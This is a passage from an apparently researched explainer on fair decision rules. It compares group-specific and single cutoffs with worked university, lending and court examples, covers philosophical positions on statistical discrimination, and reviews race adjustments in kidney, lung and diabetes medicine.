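On average, any group-blind rule without a gap therefore makes 100 correct decisions out of 200, as many as rejecting everyone would. A rule that uses the group averages 132. The loss is so large because the probability of graduating predicts an applicant's group exactly as well as it predicts graduation. Menon and Williamson similarly measure the accuracy lost to a constraint by how closely the outcome and the group are aligned.

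A feature that is irrelevant to the decision but reveals a person's group, such as hair length, would make the group-blind rule more accurate. Lipton and colleagues warn that this would give institutions a reason to collect such features.

Trained algorithms can arrive at group-specific thresholds without anyone intending it. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz examined an algorithm that balances accuracy against equal acceptance rates without seeing group membership. They used it to predict from American census records whether people earned more than $50,000. At its most accurate setting, the algorithm treated people with the same estimated probability in much the same way in both groups. When it had reduced the gap in positive prediction rates to five percentage points, it was in effect applying a lower cutoff to one group than to the other, though the cutoffs were not sharp.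 Wilms and Heitz call this one example anecdotal, but they expect other algorithms that seek the best trade-off to behave similarly.

### Partial parity and several attributes

An institution may want to narrow a gap without closing it. Zeng and colleagues show that the best rule for any permitted gap has the same form, with the smallest λ that brings the gap within the limit. They also prove that each further reduction lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. At the university, each percentage point of reduction means 0.2 fewer correct decisions, because the university always rejects someone at 0.6 or accepts someone at 0.4. With a smoother spread of probabilities, the first changes would affect people very close to 0.5 and barely reduce accuracy. The last few points before exact parity would reduce it the most, so stopping slightly short of parity could avoid a large loss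 of accuracy.

With more than two groups, the cutoff for group a under demographic parity is c + t_a/π_a, where the values of t_a add up to zero. When there are several sensitive attributes, parity can be required for each attribute separately or for their combinations. Suppose a company has equal numbers of white women, white men, black women and black men among its applicants, and accepts all the white women and black men but nobody else. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so it satisfies parity for each attribute but not for the combinations. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, derive optimal rules for both versions. The constraint can limit either the difference or the ratio between a group's rate and the overall rate.

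If the institution can use the attributes, each combination of them has its own fixed cutoff. If it can't, each person's cutoff depends on their estimated probability of belonging to each combination, which is hard to estimate from limited data. In experiments, Yang and colleagues found a larger difference between blind and group-aware methods on COMPAS data than on census data, which they think is because COMPAS has fewer records.

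### When the best rule prefers less likely candidates

The cutoffs so far all favour likelier candidates within each group. Wilms and Heitz show that whether the best rules do this depends on how one measures fairness. They consider every decision rule, including random ones, and a wide range of fairness measures based on how much each group benefits on average. For any such measure, every rule that achieves the best trade-off uses group-specific cutoffs, though the cutoffs may be equal. But some of these rules accept the people below the cutoff instead of those above it.

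The payoffs in their example could describe a treatment that saves patients who have a disease and harms those who do not. A sick patient gains 1 from treatment and a healthy one loses 1. The decision maker gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so without a fairness constraint it would treat anyone with at least a one-in-three chance of being sick. The fairness measure is the difference in average benefit between two groups.

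One way to shrink that difference is to make the better-off group worse off. Treating someone with a 20% chance of illness costs the decision maker only 0.2 but lowers the patient's expected benefit by 0.6. The best rule therefore starts by treating more and more people in the better-off group who are probably healthy. Once it treats the whole group, it can lower the group's benefit further only by withholding treatment:

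| Probability of illness | Cost to the decision maker of withholding treatment | Benefit the patient loses | Cost per unit of benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 0.925 | 0.90 | 1.03 |

Per unit of benefit lost, withholding treatment from the patients who most need it reduces the decision rule's objective less than withholding it from others. In Wilms and Heitz's simulated population, the best rule withheld treatment from these patients whenever the permitted difference in average benefit was below about 0.18.

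A doctor would have good reason to reject this rule even though it is optimal for the stated goals. The problem is that the measure counts harm to the better-off group as progress. Wilms and Heitz also allow measures based only on the worse-off group's benefit, which would give no reason to harm the other group.

Cutoffs that favour less likely candidates can be optimal under this kind of measure only if people above some probability gain from the decision and people below it lose. Demographic parity counts every acceptance as an equal benefit, so the problem can't arise there. Wilms and Heitz note that earlier researchers found similar rules for predictive parity. Their theorem covers one fairness measure at a time, so it doesn't apply to equalized odds, for which Zeng and colleagues derive cutoffs with a separate correction for each error rate.

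### Estimating the best attainable trade-off

Wilms and Heitz point out that the trade-off between performance and fairness depends only on how the probabilities are distributed in each group. An analyst who knows those distributions can try many pairs of cutoffs and keep the pairs that no other pair beats on both performance and fairness. The analyst can then check whether a real system is close to the best trade-off without building the best rule.

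*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating this tradeoff with statistical guarantees, using only each person's group and a soft label, which is the probability η of a positive outcome. Without a fairness constraint, the lowest possible error rate is the average, across people, of the smaller of η and 1 − η. In the university example, that smaller value is 0.2 for half of the 200 applicants and 0.4 for the other half. The average is 0.3, which matches the 60 expected mistakes under the single cutoff.

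To include a constraint, the method splits the data in two. It uses one part to estimate the groups' sizes and base rates, which give the cutoffs for a chosen λ. It uses the other part to estimate the error rate and the remaining gap under those cutoffs. It then repeatedly narrows the range of λ to trace the trade-off as the gap approaches zero.

The researchers tested their estimate of the limit on simulated data, on images with labels averaged over several people's judgements, and on census records with probabilities from a logistic regression. Averaged over five runs, the estimated limit was below the error rates of all but one of the competing methods at the same level of unfairness. The exception optimises a different lower bound, which real classifiers may never reach.

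The guarantees assume that the soft labels are the true probabilities and that λ is fixed rather than chosen from the data by the search. Errors in a trained model's probabilities can make the limit misleading. If a model estimated 0.9 and 0.1 for the university's applicants whose true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the estimated minimum error rate would fall from 30% to 25%, although no rule based on the same information could do better than 30%.

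## Is it fair to apply different decision rules to different groups?

The university can now equalise its admission rates with the smallest possible loss of accuracy by admitting some applicants from B with a 40% chance of graduating and rejecting some from A with a 60% chance. Whether it should is a moral question. Psychologists argued about it long before computer scientists did, because schools and employers used tests to select people. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace that debate in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* and find that some of its definitions of fairness are similar or identical to current ones in machine learning.

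### Three positions from the debate about tests

In 1976 the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt published *Critical Analysis of the Statistical and Ethical Implications of Various Definitions of Test Bias*. They described three ethical positions, each of which allows a different use of group membership:

| Position | Whom to select | Group in the prediction | Group in the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
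| Unqualified individualism | The people with the best predictions, based on everything known about them | Required if it improves accuracy | Not allowed |
| Qualified individualism | The people with the best predictions, ignoring race, sex and similar traits | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Quotas | A fair share of each group | Allowed | Usually needed |

Suppose again that applicants with a grade average of 3.0 have a 60% chance of graduating if they are in A and a 40% chance if they are in B. With a cutoff of 50%, an unqualified individualist accepts those from A and rejects those from B. A qualified individualist has to give all of them the same estimate and decision. Under a quota, applicants compete only with others from their own group, so a 3.0 might be enough in B but too low in A.

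Quotas resemble demographic parity but can differ from it, because a quota can be based on a population other than the applicants. If A makes up 70% of the city's residents but half of the applicants, a quota based on residents gives A 70 of every 100 places, whereas demographic parity gives it 50. People also disagree about what counts as a quota. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action*, an early dispute in the United States was whether the hiring "goals" that the government imposed on its contractors were really quotas.

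Qualified individualism leaves open what to do about features that reveal a person's group. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues pointed out in 2018, literacy tests kept African Americans from voting until the 1960s without mentioning race. But banning every feature that correlates with group would leave little to predict with. In the 2023 revision of their paper, they examine definitions of fairness that also forbid indirect influence, such as the effect of race on schooling and so on test scores. They prove that one prominent definition would force a college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

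Hunter and Schmidt considered the three positions incompatible. They also thought that no one could define the fair use of tests statistically without analyzing what causes the differences between groups.

### One cutoff for everyone's estimated risk

The 2018 version of the paper defends a form of unqualified individualism, in which an institution should estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can, using group membership if that helps, and then apply one cutoff to everyone. The earlier derivation showed that this rule minimises the total harm from mistakes when a given mistake is equally harmful in either group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add two arguments that the rule is also fair.

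One argument relies on economists' distinction between statistical and taste-based discrimination. In statistical discrimination, a decision maker uses group membership to achieve an unprejudiced goal more efficiently, as when car insurers charge men more because men have more accidents. In taste-based discrimination, the decision maker sacrifices some of that goal to avoid dealing with certain people. Gary Becker, who introduced the idea of taste-based discrimination, also applied it to employers who are merely ignorant of how good some workers are. Similarly, a court sacrifices public safety when it detains one defendant and releases another who poses a higher risk. Applying a single cutoff to accurate risk estimates prevents this, but a group-blind rule can overstate women's risk and so detain women who are less dangerous than some of the men it releases.

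The other argument is that using different cutoffs can hurt both groups. Most violent crime is committed by someone the victim knows, and borrowers who default damage their own credit. If the harms and benefits of decisions stay mostly within each community, the cutoff that is best for society is also best for each community separately. The paper illustrates this with data from Broward County, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Suppose the best cutoff for detention is a 25% risk. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is then to lower the cutoff for white defendants to 17% and raise it for black defendants to 31%. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its argument only makes sense this way round.) Courts would then detain some white defendants who should go free and release some black defendants who should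 be detained, exposing black communities to more crime.

This argument is weaker in university admissions, where places are scarce and a decision that helps one group usually hurts the other. Besides unequal harm from detention, Corbett-Davies and colleagues list cases in which a single cutoff may be wrong. A cautious decision maker may care that risk is more uncertain in one group, and a lender that can't fund every qualified borrower may decide to prioritize some groups.

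The view also requires more than calibrated scores. Suppose the university ignored everything about applicants from B except their group. It would estimate a 40% chance of graduating for each of them and reject them all. These estimates would be calibrated and everyone would face the same cutoff, but the 30 applicants from B with a 60% or higher chance of graduating would lose their places. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A single cutoff is therefore fair only if the institution has made a serious effort to tell individuals apart in every group.

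### Why equal standards produce unequal error rates

Infra-marginality explains why the university's single cutoff looks lenient towards A, with a false positive rate of 50% for A and 17% for B. Whether two groups face the same standard depends on what happens to people at the margin, close to the cutoff, but a false positive rate is an average over everyone who would not graduate.

The false positive rate can therefore change even when nobody is treated differently. Suppose that 40 more people from A apply, each with a 20% chance of graduating, and the university rejects them all. About 32 would not have graduated, which raises the number of applicants in A who would not graduate from 40 to 72. The university still wrongly accepts 20 people, so the false positive rate falls from 50% to 28%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a more troubling version, in which police begin arresting many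 black people for minor drug offences. If courts release these new defendants because they are unlikely to be violent, the false positive rate for black defendants falls, even though the arrests arguably harm black communities.

A high false positive rate doesn't show that predictions are poor, either. In the Broward data, the researchers' model ranked black defendants by risk slightly more accurately than white defendants, with scores of 0.76 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then discarded increasing amounts of information about black defendants until the false positive rates matched, which lowered the score for black defendants to 0.57.

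The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman defends a different use of error rates in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that accurate scores bear on what an institution should believe about people, whereas fairness is mainly about how it acts. She suggests comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, because a difference may indicate that the institution takes mistakes about one group more seriously than mistakes about the other. The university wrongly accepts 20 applicants and wrongly rejects 10 in A, but wrongly accepts 10 and wrongly rejects 20 in B, so it seems to give applicants from A the benefit of the doubt.

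Infra-marginality provides an innocent explanation for the unequal ratio, since the university weighs both kinds of mistake equally in both groups. This does not refute Hellman's claim, because she treats an unequal ratio as a reason for suspicion and not as unfairness in itself. She also thinks that more accurate predictions would reduce the problem, so her position is closer to the single-threshold view than to a parity constraint.

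*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) measures departures from the single-threshold ideal. It defines "infra-marginality" as the share of people whose decision differs from the one they would get under a single cutoff on their true probability. The university's best rule for demographic parity changes 40 of 200 decisions, so its infra-marginality is 20%. In experiments on income and medical data, putting more weight on group fairness increased this share. This result is almost true by definition, because the measure counts any departure from a single cutoff as a fault.

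They also prove that a classifier's infra-marginality differs from its error rate by at most a fixed amount, which depends on how close people's true probabilities are to 0 or 1. This suggests accuracy protects individuals, but the guarantee is weak when outcomes are uncertain. At the university, the limit is 30 percentage points, so an error rate of 34% ensures only that infra-marginality is no higher than 64%.

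### What people think of unequal performance

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested whether people accept unequal results when the groups differ. Their survey described a hospital system that predicts cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Each question gave the accuracy of a model trained on each group alone and the amount of training data for each group. Participants then rated three possible final systems from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair). If the separate models had been 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, for instance, the options were:

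| Option | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Match the better group | 88% | 88% |
| Match the average | 83% | 83% |
| Keep the difference | 88% | 78% |

The survey asked 28 questions, combining seven versions of the accuracy information with four versions of the data information. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred the two options that treated the groups equally. When they had no information about accuracy, they preferred the first. But when the separate models differed by 10 percentage points, keeping the difference got the highest average rating in all four versions of the data information. Participants rated it significantly higher than matching the average, but its lead over matching the better group was less certain.

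Participants also seemed to consider why the groups differed. When Race A had more data and better predictions, their ratings of the three options did not differ significantly, perhaps because unequal data collection could explain the gap. When Race A had more data but worse predictions, presumably because its cases were harder, participants favoured keeping the difference in three of four comparisons.

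Tong and colleagues conclude that parity metrics can conflict with people's sense of fairness. However, they varied the models' accuracy, not how common cancer was in each group, and they did not ask participants about cutoffs, false positives or false negatives. The preference is also hard to interpret. Participants tended to consider it less fair to raise Race B's accuracy to Race A's level than to leave Race B with worse predictions, even though raising it would not have hurt Race A. The researchers suggest that people may have treated the original accuracies as a reference point. If so, the ratings are weak evidence that people support a single cutoff.

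The sample was also narrow, because the researchers recruited mainly through a university's engineering department, student dormitories and data science groups. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 didn't finish, and only 85 met the criteria for inclusion. Each participant rated all three options, but the researchers used statistical tests that assume the ratings of each option came from different people, so the significance levels are only approximate.

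### Trusting the labels

A single cutoff treats people equally only with respect to the outcome the institution predicts. If the records miss some of group B's graduates, a cutoff of 0.5 on everyone's probability of being recorded as a graduate holds group B to a higher standard than group A.

Biswas and colleagues, who support a single threshold, acknowledge that their measure is useful only if the outcome is objective and the data represent the whole population, including people who received negative decisions. They give weapon searches as a good case, because a weapon is either there or not, and success at school as a bad one. By that standard, the case for a single threshold is weakest for the kind of decision the university has to make.

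Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that biased labels are a reason to find better labels, and that parity constraints don't generally correct the bias. Blum and Stangl showed that equal opportunity can correct it, but only under strict assumptions, so neither approach is guaranteed to work for a university that merely suspects bias.

### Judging people by their group

Even with perfect labels, using group membership to predict can seem unfair to individuals. Suppose average ability is 70 in A and 60 in B, and a test measures ability without bias but with some random error. If 80% of the variation in scores within each group reflects real differences in ability, the usual best estimate is

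estimated ability = 0.8 × score + 0.2 × group average

An applicant who scores 70 has an estimated ability of 70 in A and 68 in B. Someone from B has to score 72.5 to get an estimate of 70. The economist Edmund Phelps described this kind of statistical discrimination in 1972. It can happen without prejudice or a biased test, because a high score is more likely to be partly luck when it comes from a group with a lower average. But an applicant from B whose ability is 70 has to score higher than an equally able applicant from A to get the same estimate, because of how other people in B perform.

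One reply is that all predictions work this way. As Binns argued, judging someone by their grades also means judging them by what happened to others with the same grades. Leaving group out still involves generalising, and the generalisation can be worse, as it is for women in Broward County. Group also matters less as the university learns more about individuals. If 95% of the variation in scores reflected ability, the estimate for the applicant from B would rise to 69.5. An institution that relies heavily on group membership might therefore do better to improve its test.

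The reply doesn't explain why generalising from race seems worse than generalising from grades. Hellman offers an explanation in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008). She argues that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans some of them by treating them as having lower moral worth, even if the distinction is accurate. Whether a distinction demeans people depends on its history and social meaning. On this account, a tool that lowers women's risk scores to match how rarely they reoffend may be acceptable, while demanding higher test scores from a historically oppressed group may not be, even if both adjustments improve accuracy equally.

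Ustun and colleagues require that each group benefit from having its own model. This requirement would also permit the tool for women, but it suits applicants from B less well, because they want places more than accurate predictions.

### Building on past injustice

Hellman raises another objection in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018). She argues that people have a moral reason not to make an earlier injustice worse, even if they did not commit it. For example, an insurer might charge victims of domestic violence more for life insurance because they are more likely to die young. The prediction is accurate, but the insurer uses the effects of one wrong as a reason to disadvantage the victim again. A university does something similar if it rejects applicants from B because bad schools have left them less well prepared.

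This objection applies even if WYSIWYG is true, unlike the worry about labels. Corbett-Davies and colleagues agree that past discrimination produced the differences in reoffending. They answer that this doesn't make estimates of a person's present risk inaccurate, and that altering the estimates to achieve parity may not lead to better results. Policymakers can try to reduce the differences directly. The answer is persuasive about prediction, but Hellman's principle concerns what the institution does with the prediction, and a university could keep its estimates and still change its cutoff.

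Her principle also explains why Hertweck and colleagues' prenatal therapy example has a different answer from university admissions. An accurate rule reproduces an unjust difference in both cases, but it adds to the harm only in admissions, where it gives fewer places to the group that had worse schools. In the therapy example, pollution made green children more likely to need the therapy, so an accurate test gave more help to the group that had suffered the injustice.

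Still, the principle provides only one reason among others, and it doesn't determine how far the cutoff should move. The university would also have to consider whether students it admits at a lower cutoff will get enough support to graduate. The principle also doesn't establish that demographic parity is the right standard, since bad schools may have caused some or all of the gap in preparation, or may affect many applicants from A as well.

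### How a rule changes the incentive to qualify

The single-threshold calculation takes people's qualifications as given. But a student who expects to be rejected anyway has less reason to study. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, model this effect. Each person decides whether to become qualified, at a cost that varies from person to person. Everyone who is accepted receives a reward w, whether they are qualified or not. Becoming qualified is therefore worthwhile if

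w × (true positive rate − false positive rate) > cost

where both rates are those of the person's own group. The institution then chooses the rule that is most profitable given how many people in each group are qualified, people respond to the new rule, and the process repeats.

Suppose each group has 100 people, the reward is 0.5, and the costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the university could identify qualified people perfectly, half of each group would qualify. It uses a test that understates the ability of people in B. Everyone in B who scores above 50 is qualified, whereas in A everyone above 70 is. Scores are spread evenly among the qualified people in each group and among the unqualified. These are the results if the university gains as much from accepting a qualified person as it loses from accepting an unqualified one:

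| Rule | Qualified in A | Qualified in B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cutoff of 70 | 50% | 30% |
| Shared cutoff of 50 | 36% | 50% |
| Cutoffs of 70 for A and 50 for B | 50% | 50% |

With a shared cutoff of 70, only 60% of the qualified people in B get in, so fewer people in B make the effort. The university has no reason to lower the cutoff to 50, because that would admit 12 more qualified people from B but also 14 unqualified people from A. A shared cutoff of 50 would also persist once in place, so which group loses depends on where the process started. With separate cutoffs, the university would not have to favor one group at the other's expense.

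Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If each group has a perfect rule of its own, using those separate rules leads to the highest possible qualification rate in every group. At least one group then has a higher rate than it would under a shared rule, unless some shared rule is also perfect.

Without perfect rules, separate treatment can trap a group. Keep the same reward and costs, but suppose the university has only a pass-or-fail test that 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people pass in either group. At first 30% of A and 15% of B are qualified:

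| People who pass | Qualified | Unqualified | Share qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| Group B | 12 | 17 | 41% |
| Both | 36 | 31 | 54% |

If the university judges the groups separately, it accepts people from A who pass and rejects everyone from B. Nobody in B then has a reason to become qualified, so the share of B that is qualified falls to zero and stays there. If the university has to use one rule for both groups, accepting everyone who passes is still profitable. People in B then have the same incentive as people in A, and the share of B that is qualified rises to 30%. The university does worse at first but better later, because eventually 30% of each group is qualified, instead of 30% of A and nobody in B.

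In this example, separate treatment means following the single-threshold view, using group membership to get the best estimate and then applying a 50% cutoff to everyone. Qualified individualism turns out better for B and, in time, for the university. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that separate rules can harm a group that starts with a low qualification rate. They find that helping the disadvantaged group with the cost of becoming qualified works whether or not perfect rules exist.

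The model assumes that everyone wants to be accepted, knows how their group is treated and responds rationally. It also assumes that the institution knows each group's error rates exactly. If its records of who is qualified were biased, it might not find the right rules even where perfect ones exist. The results show what can happen, and an institution would need evidence about how people actually behave to know which case it is in.

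### When a fairer policy later costs the lender less

Decisions can also change people directly. A borrower who repays a loan gets a better credit score, and one who defaults gets a worse score. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (November 2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo ask when a fairer policy would also be better for the lender after these changes. They consider a lender that sets a score cutoff for each group and chooses how much weight to give fairness relative to its own losses. After one round of decisions, they compare the policies again, each on the population it produced.

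The result is clearest for Rawlsian fairness, which here means minimising the burden on the worse-off group, for example its rejection rate. Suppose that accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point leaves that person, on average, cheaper for the lender to deal with than rejecting them would. Then for any policy that gives fairness little or no weight, some fairer policy is at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group in the next round, and better for at least one of them.

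For example, a lender that earns 1 from each repaid loan and loses 5 from each default breaks even on average on an applicant with an 83% chance of repaying. If the applicant repays and their chance of repaying the next loan rises to 90%, the lender can expect to earn 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on that loan. The applicant has an 83% chance of repaying the first loan, so accepting them now is worth about 0.33 in expected later profit, while rejecting them is worth nothing. The same reasoning applies to applicants just below the break-even point, because the lender expects to lose very little on them today.

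Valdrighi and his co-authors simulated 500,000 applicants using American credit scores, which range from 300 to 850. At first, the lender's most profitable cutoffs were about 600 for white applicants and 655 for Black applicants, because the same score went with different repayment rates. In all three simulations below, a default lowered the score by 150 points and a rejection lowered it by 50:

| Score gained by repaying | Fairness weights worse than some higher weight | Cutoff for Black applicants at the first weight that is not |
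|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | Below 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | Below 0.27 | 550 |

The cutoff for white applicants did not change. The result was different under egalitarian fairness, which minimises the difference between the groups. That can mean accepting fewer people from the advantaged group, so the lender benefits only if its gain on one group outweighs its loss on the other. When repaying added 75 points, the gain did not outweigh the loss. White applicants made up 88% of the population, and the lender's later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

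A gain for the institution also doesn't prove that borrowers are better off. The researchers simulated an extreme case in which repaying never raised a score and defaulting lowered it by 150. A fairer policy still looked better later if the lender measured its success by accuracy, because borrowers who had defaulted were now easier to reject correctly, even though Black applicants' average chance of repaying had fallen. The lender gained nothing if it measured success by profit and loss on the loans it made.

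The analysis covers one round of changes. It assumes that rejection never improves anyone's score and that a given score always implies the same chance of repayment. It also leaves out the lender's first-round losses, which are tiny for applicants near the break-even point but may not be when a cutoff falls from 655 to 550.

The theorem is also a weaker argument for group-specific rules than it first appears. In the simulations, the lender would gain from accepting slightly riskier applicants in either group, because repayment raises borrowers' scores in both. A lender that looked ahead might therefore lower both cutoffs. Later effects justify treating the groups differently only if accepting someone does more good in one group than in the other, or if the lender cares more about the worse-off group.

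### Choosing a rule by its consequences

The 2018 paper already included the argument that later effects could justify different standards, for example if lending more freely to one group improved the distribution of wealth in the long run, or if a diverse student body benefited all students. The 2023 revision makes consequences the main test of a policy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues contrast diabetes screening, where people largely agree on what a good policy would achieve, with college admissions, where people weigh academic preparation and diversity differently. They prove that for a natural range of such preferences, many popular fairness constraints almost always lead to policies that everyone in that range would consider worse than some available alternative. In their admissions example, the constraints produce a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than it could have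 been.

This is an argument against parity constraints, but it no longer implies that everyone should face the same cutoff. If the university values diversity for its own sake, it can give each admission from B some extra value and weigh that against the loss of accuracy. Admitting an applicant from B with a 40% chance of graduating lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2. If the university values an additional student from B more than that, it should admit the applicant, and its cutoff for B will be lower than its cutoff for A. The acceptance rates may still differ, because the university lowered the cutoff to admit more students from B, not to equalize the rates.

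## What happened when medicine and the courts used or dropped group-specific rules?

For decades, American doctors have used formulas that include the patient's race, and some jurisdictions have assessed male and female offenders with different tools. Most of these rules change the estimate but not the cutoff, as the single-threshold view recommends. Since 2020, medical organisations have removed race from several formulas, and researchers have studied some of the results.

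### The race term in kidney tests

Doctors judge how well kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is cumbersome, so laboratories estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. An equation from 1999 multiplied the estimate by 1.18 if the patient was Black. A later, simplified version used 1.21, and a new equation in 2009 used 1.159. The developers justified the multipliers by saying that Black people have more creatinine in their blood on average. The 1999 equation was based on data from 1,628 patients, 12% of them Black. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the study's staff decided who counted as Black, probably by looking at patients' skin.

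A higher estimate means healthier kidneys. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. Under the 2009 equation, a Black patient's estimate before the multiplication had to fall to 17.3. This lower threshold was correct if the patient's kidneys worked better than the creatinine level indicated, but otherwise the patient lost waiting time.

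Williams (2023) defends the race term in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, arguing that the adjusted equations led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same directly measured GFR. On this view, the term corrected for a feature that meant different things in the two groups. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, had already questioned the usual explanation for this difference, that Black people are more muscular. They argued that while the cause was uncertain, doctors should prefer practices that might reduce health inequities.

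The two sides disagreed about whether the same creatinine level indicated the same kidney function in everyone. Neither assumed that kidney disease was equally common across racial groups, as the "we're all equal" (WAE) worldview would, since Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to suffer kidney failure.

In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended that all the country's laboratories use a new equation that omits race. Its developers had fitted it to all patients together instead of deleting the race multiplier from the old one. If creatinine is related to GFR differently in the two groups, such an equation will underestimate GFR for Black patients and overestimate it for everyone else.

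The later evidence is mixed. *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* found the new equation more accurate than the old one for both Black and white participants. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* compared estimates with directly measured GFR in England and found the new equation less accurate for Black people than for white people. But removing the multiplier from the old equation did not significantly reduce its accuracy for Black people in that study, so the multiplier, which was fitted to American patients, may not have suited English ones.

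A better blood test may make the choice unnecessary. The English study found no evidence that the accuracy of equations using cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter, differed by ethnicity. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled earlier studies of equations that combine cystatin C with creatinine. The average error was −1.8 units for both Black and non-Black participants, although the estimate for Black participants was much less certain.

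### Who gained and lost from the new equation

According to one projection from national survey data, the new equation would increase diagnoses of chronic kidney disease by 11% among Black adults and reduce them by 20% among other adults. Williams cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would no longer have a diagnosis. *When equations disagree* describes a cohort in which up to 29% of patients no longer met the criteria. These figures compare one estimate with another, so they can't show how many of these people were really ill.

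A lower GFR estimate isn't always better for a patient, because doctors also use GFR to decide who can safely take a drug. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes simulations with 340 Black patients from past cancer trials. Deleting the race multiplier from the 2009 equation increased the number who would have been ineligible for a drug or received an adjusted dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. The refitted equation should have a smaller effect.

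The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant rules, banned race-based estimates of kidney function in June 2022. The ban did not help Black patients who had already joined the waiting list late. Since January 2023, OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* has required hospitals to search old records for Black candidates who would have qualified sooner without the race term, and to credit them with the lost time.

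According to HealthDay (2026), a study by Khazanchi and colleagues found that 21,119 candidates had received credit by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. When the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate for other candidates changed by a statistically insignificant 0.6. Both rates then declined at the same pace. A general improvement in transplant care would have raised both rates, though something else might have helped Black candidates when the policy began.

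Donor kidneys are scarce, so moving one candidate up the list moves others down. Black candidates made up 31% of the study's candidates. If the number of kidneys had been fixed, their gain would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for the others. The study detected no such loss, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) notes that the overall transplant rate rose during the same period, so growth in the supply of kidneys may have offset the loss.

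Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any waiting-time credit. Some of the others were not diagnosed until their kidneys failed, and some lacked the necessary records. At one hospital, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 of 274 eligible patients received credit, while 104 did not have the required laboratory results. OPTN tightened its instructions to hospitals in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), which took effect that September.

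### Lung function norms

A lung function test compares how much air a patient can blow out with a norm for healthy people of the same age, sex and height. Vyas and her co-authors report that American devices lowered the norm by 10–15% for Black patients and 4–6% for Asian patients. If the norm is 4 litres for a white patient, a 15% reduction makes it 3.4 litres for a Black patient. A Black patient who blows out 3 litres then reaches 88% of the adjusted norm but only 75% of the unadjusted one, so the adjustment can make lung disease look milder.

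The test measures air volume accurately in either case, but people disagree about what volume counts as healthy. Separate norms treat the lower average volume among Black people as harmless variation. If pollution or poverty caused the difference, the norms hide damage, which would be an example of what Hertweck and her co-authors call life's bias. More measurements of the same kind can't settle which explanation is right, because both predict the same averages.

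In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended replacing the separate norms with a single one. As with kidneys, the effect on a patient depends on the medical decision being made. A result that looks worse could help someone get treatment for lung disease, but it could also make a surgeon less willing to remove part of a cancerous lung.

### Better predictions with small benefits

Diabetes screening is a simpler case, because a blood test shows who has the disease and screening one person doesn't prevent another from being screened. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used survey and laboratory data on about 18,000 American adults to compare a model based on age and body mass index with one that also included race and ethnicity. Screening is usually worthwhile for people whose risk is above about 1.5%.

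Without race as an input, the model's estimates were badly wrong for some groups. Among Asian Americans with an estimated risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes. Among white Americans with an estimated risk of 2%, slightly under 1.5% did. Screening based on these estimates would therefore miss some Asian Americans who should be screened and include some white Americans who didn't need it. Adding family history, income, insurance and other features did not eliminate these errors.

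To find out how much this mattered, the researchers set the cost of screening someone at 1 and the benefit of detecting diabetes at 70. The expected net benefit of screening a person with risk p is then 70p − 1, which is zero at about 1.4%. If screening costs $100, these are the average gains from including race:

| Group | Same decision under both models | Average gain per person |
|---|---|---|
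| Asian | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

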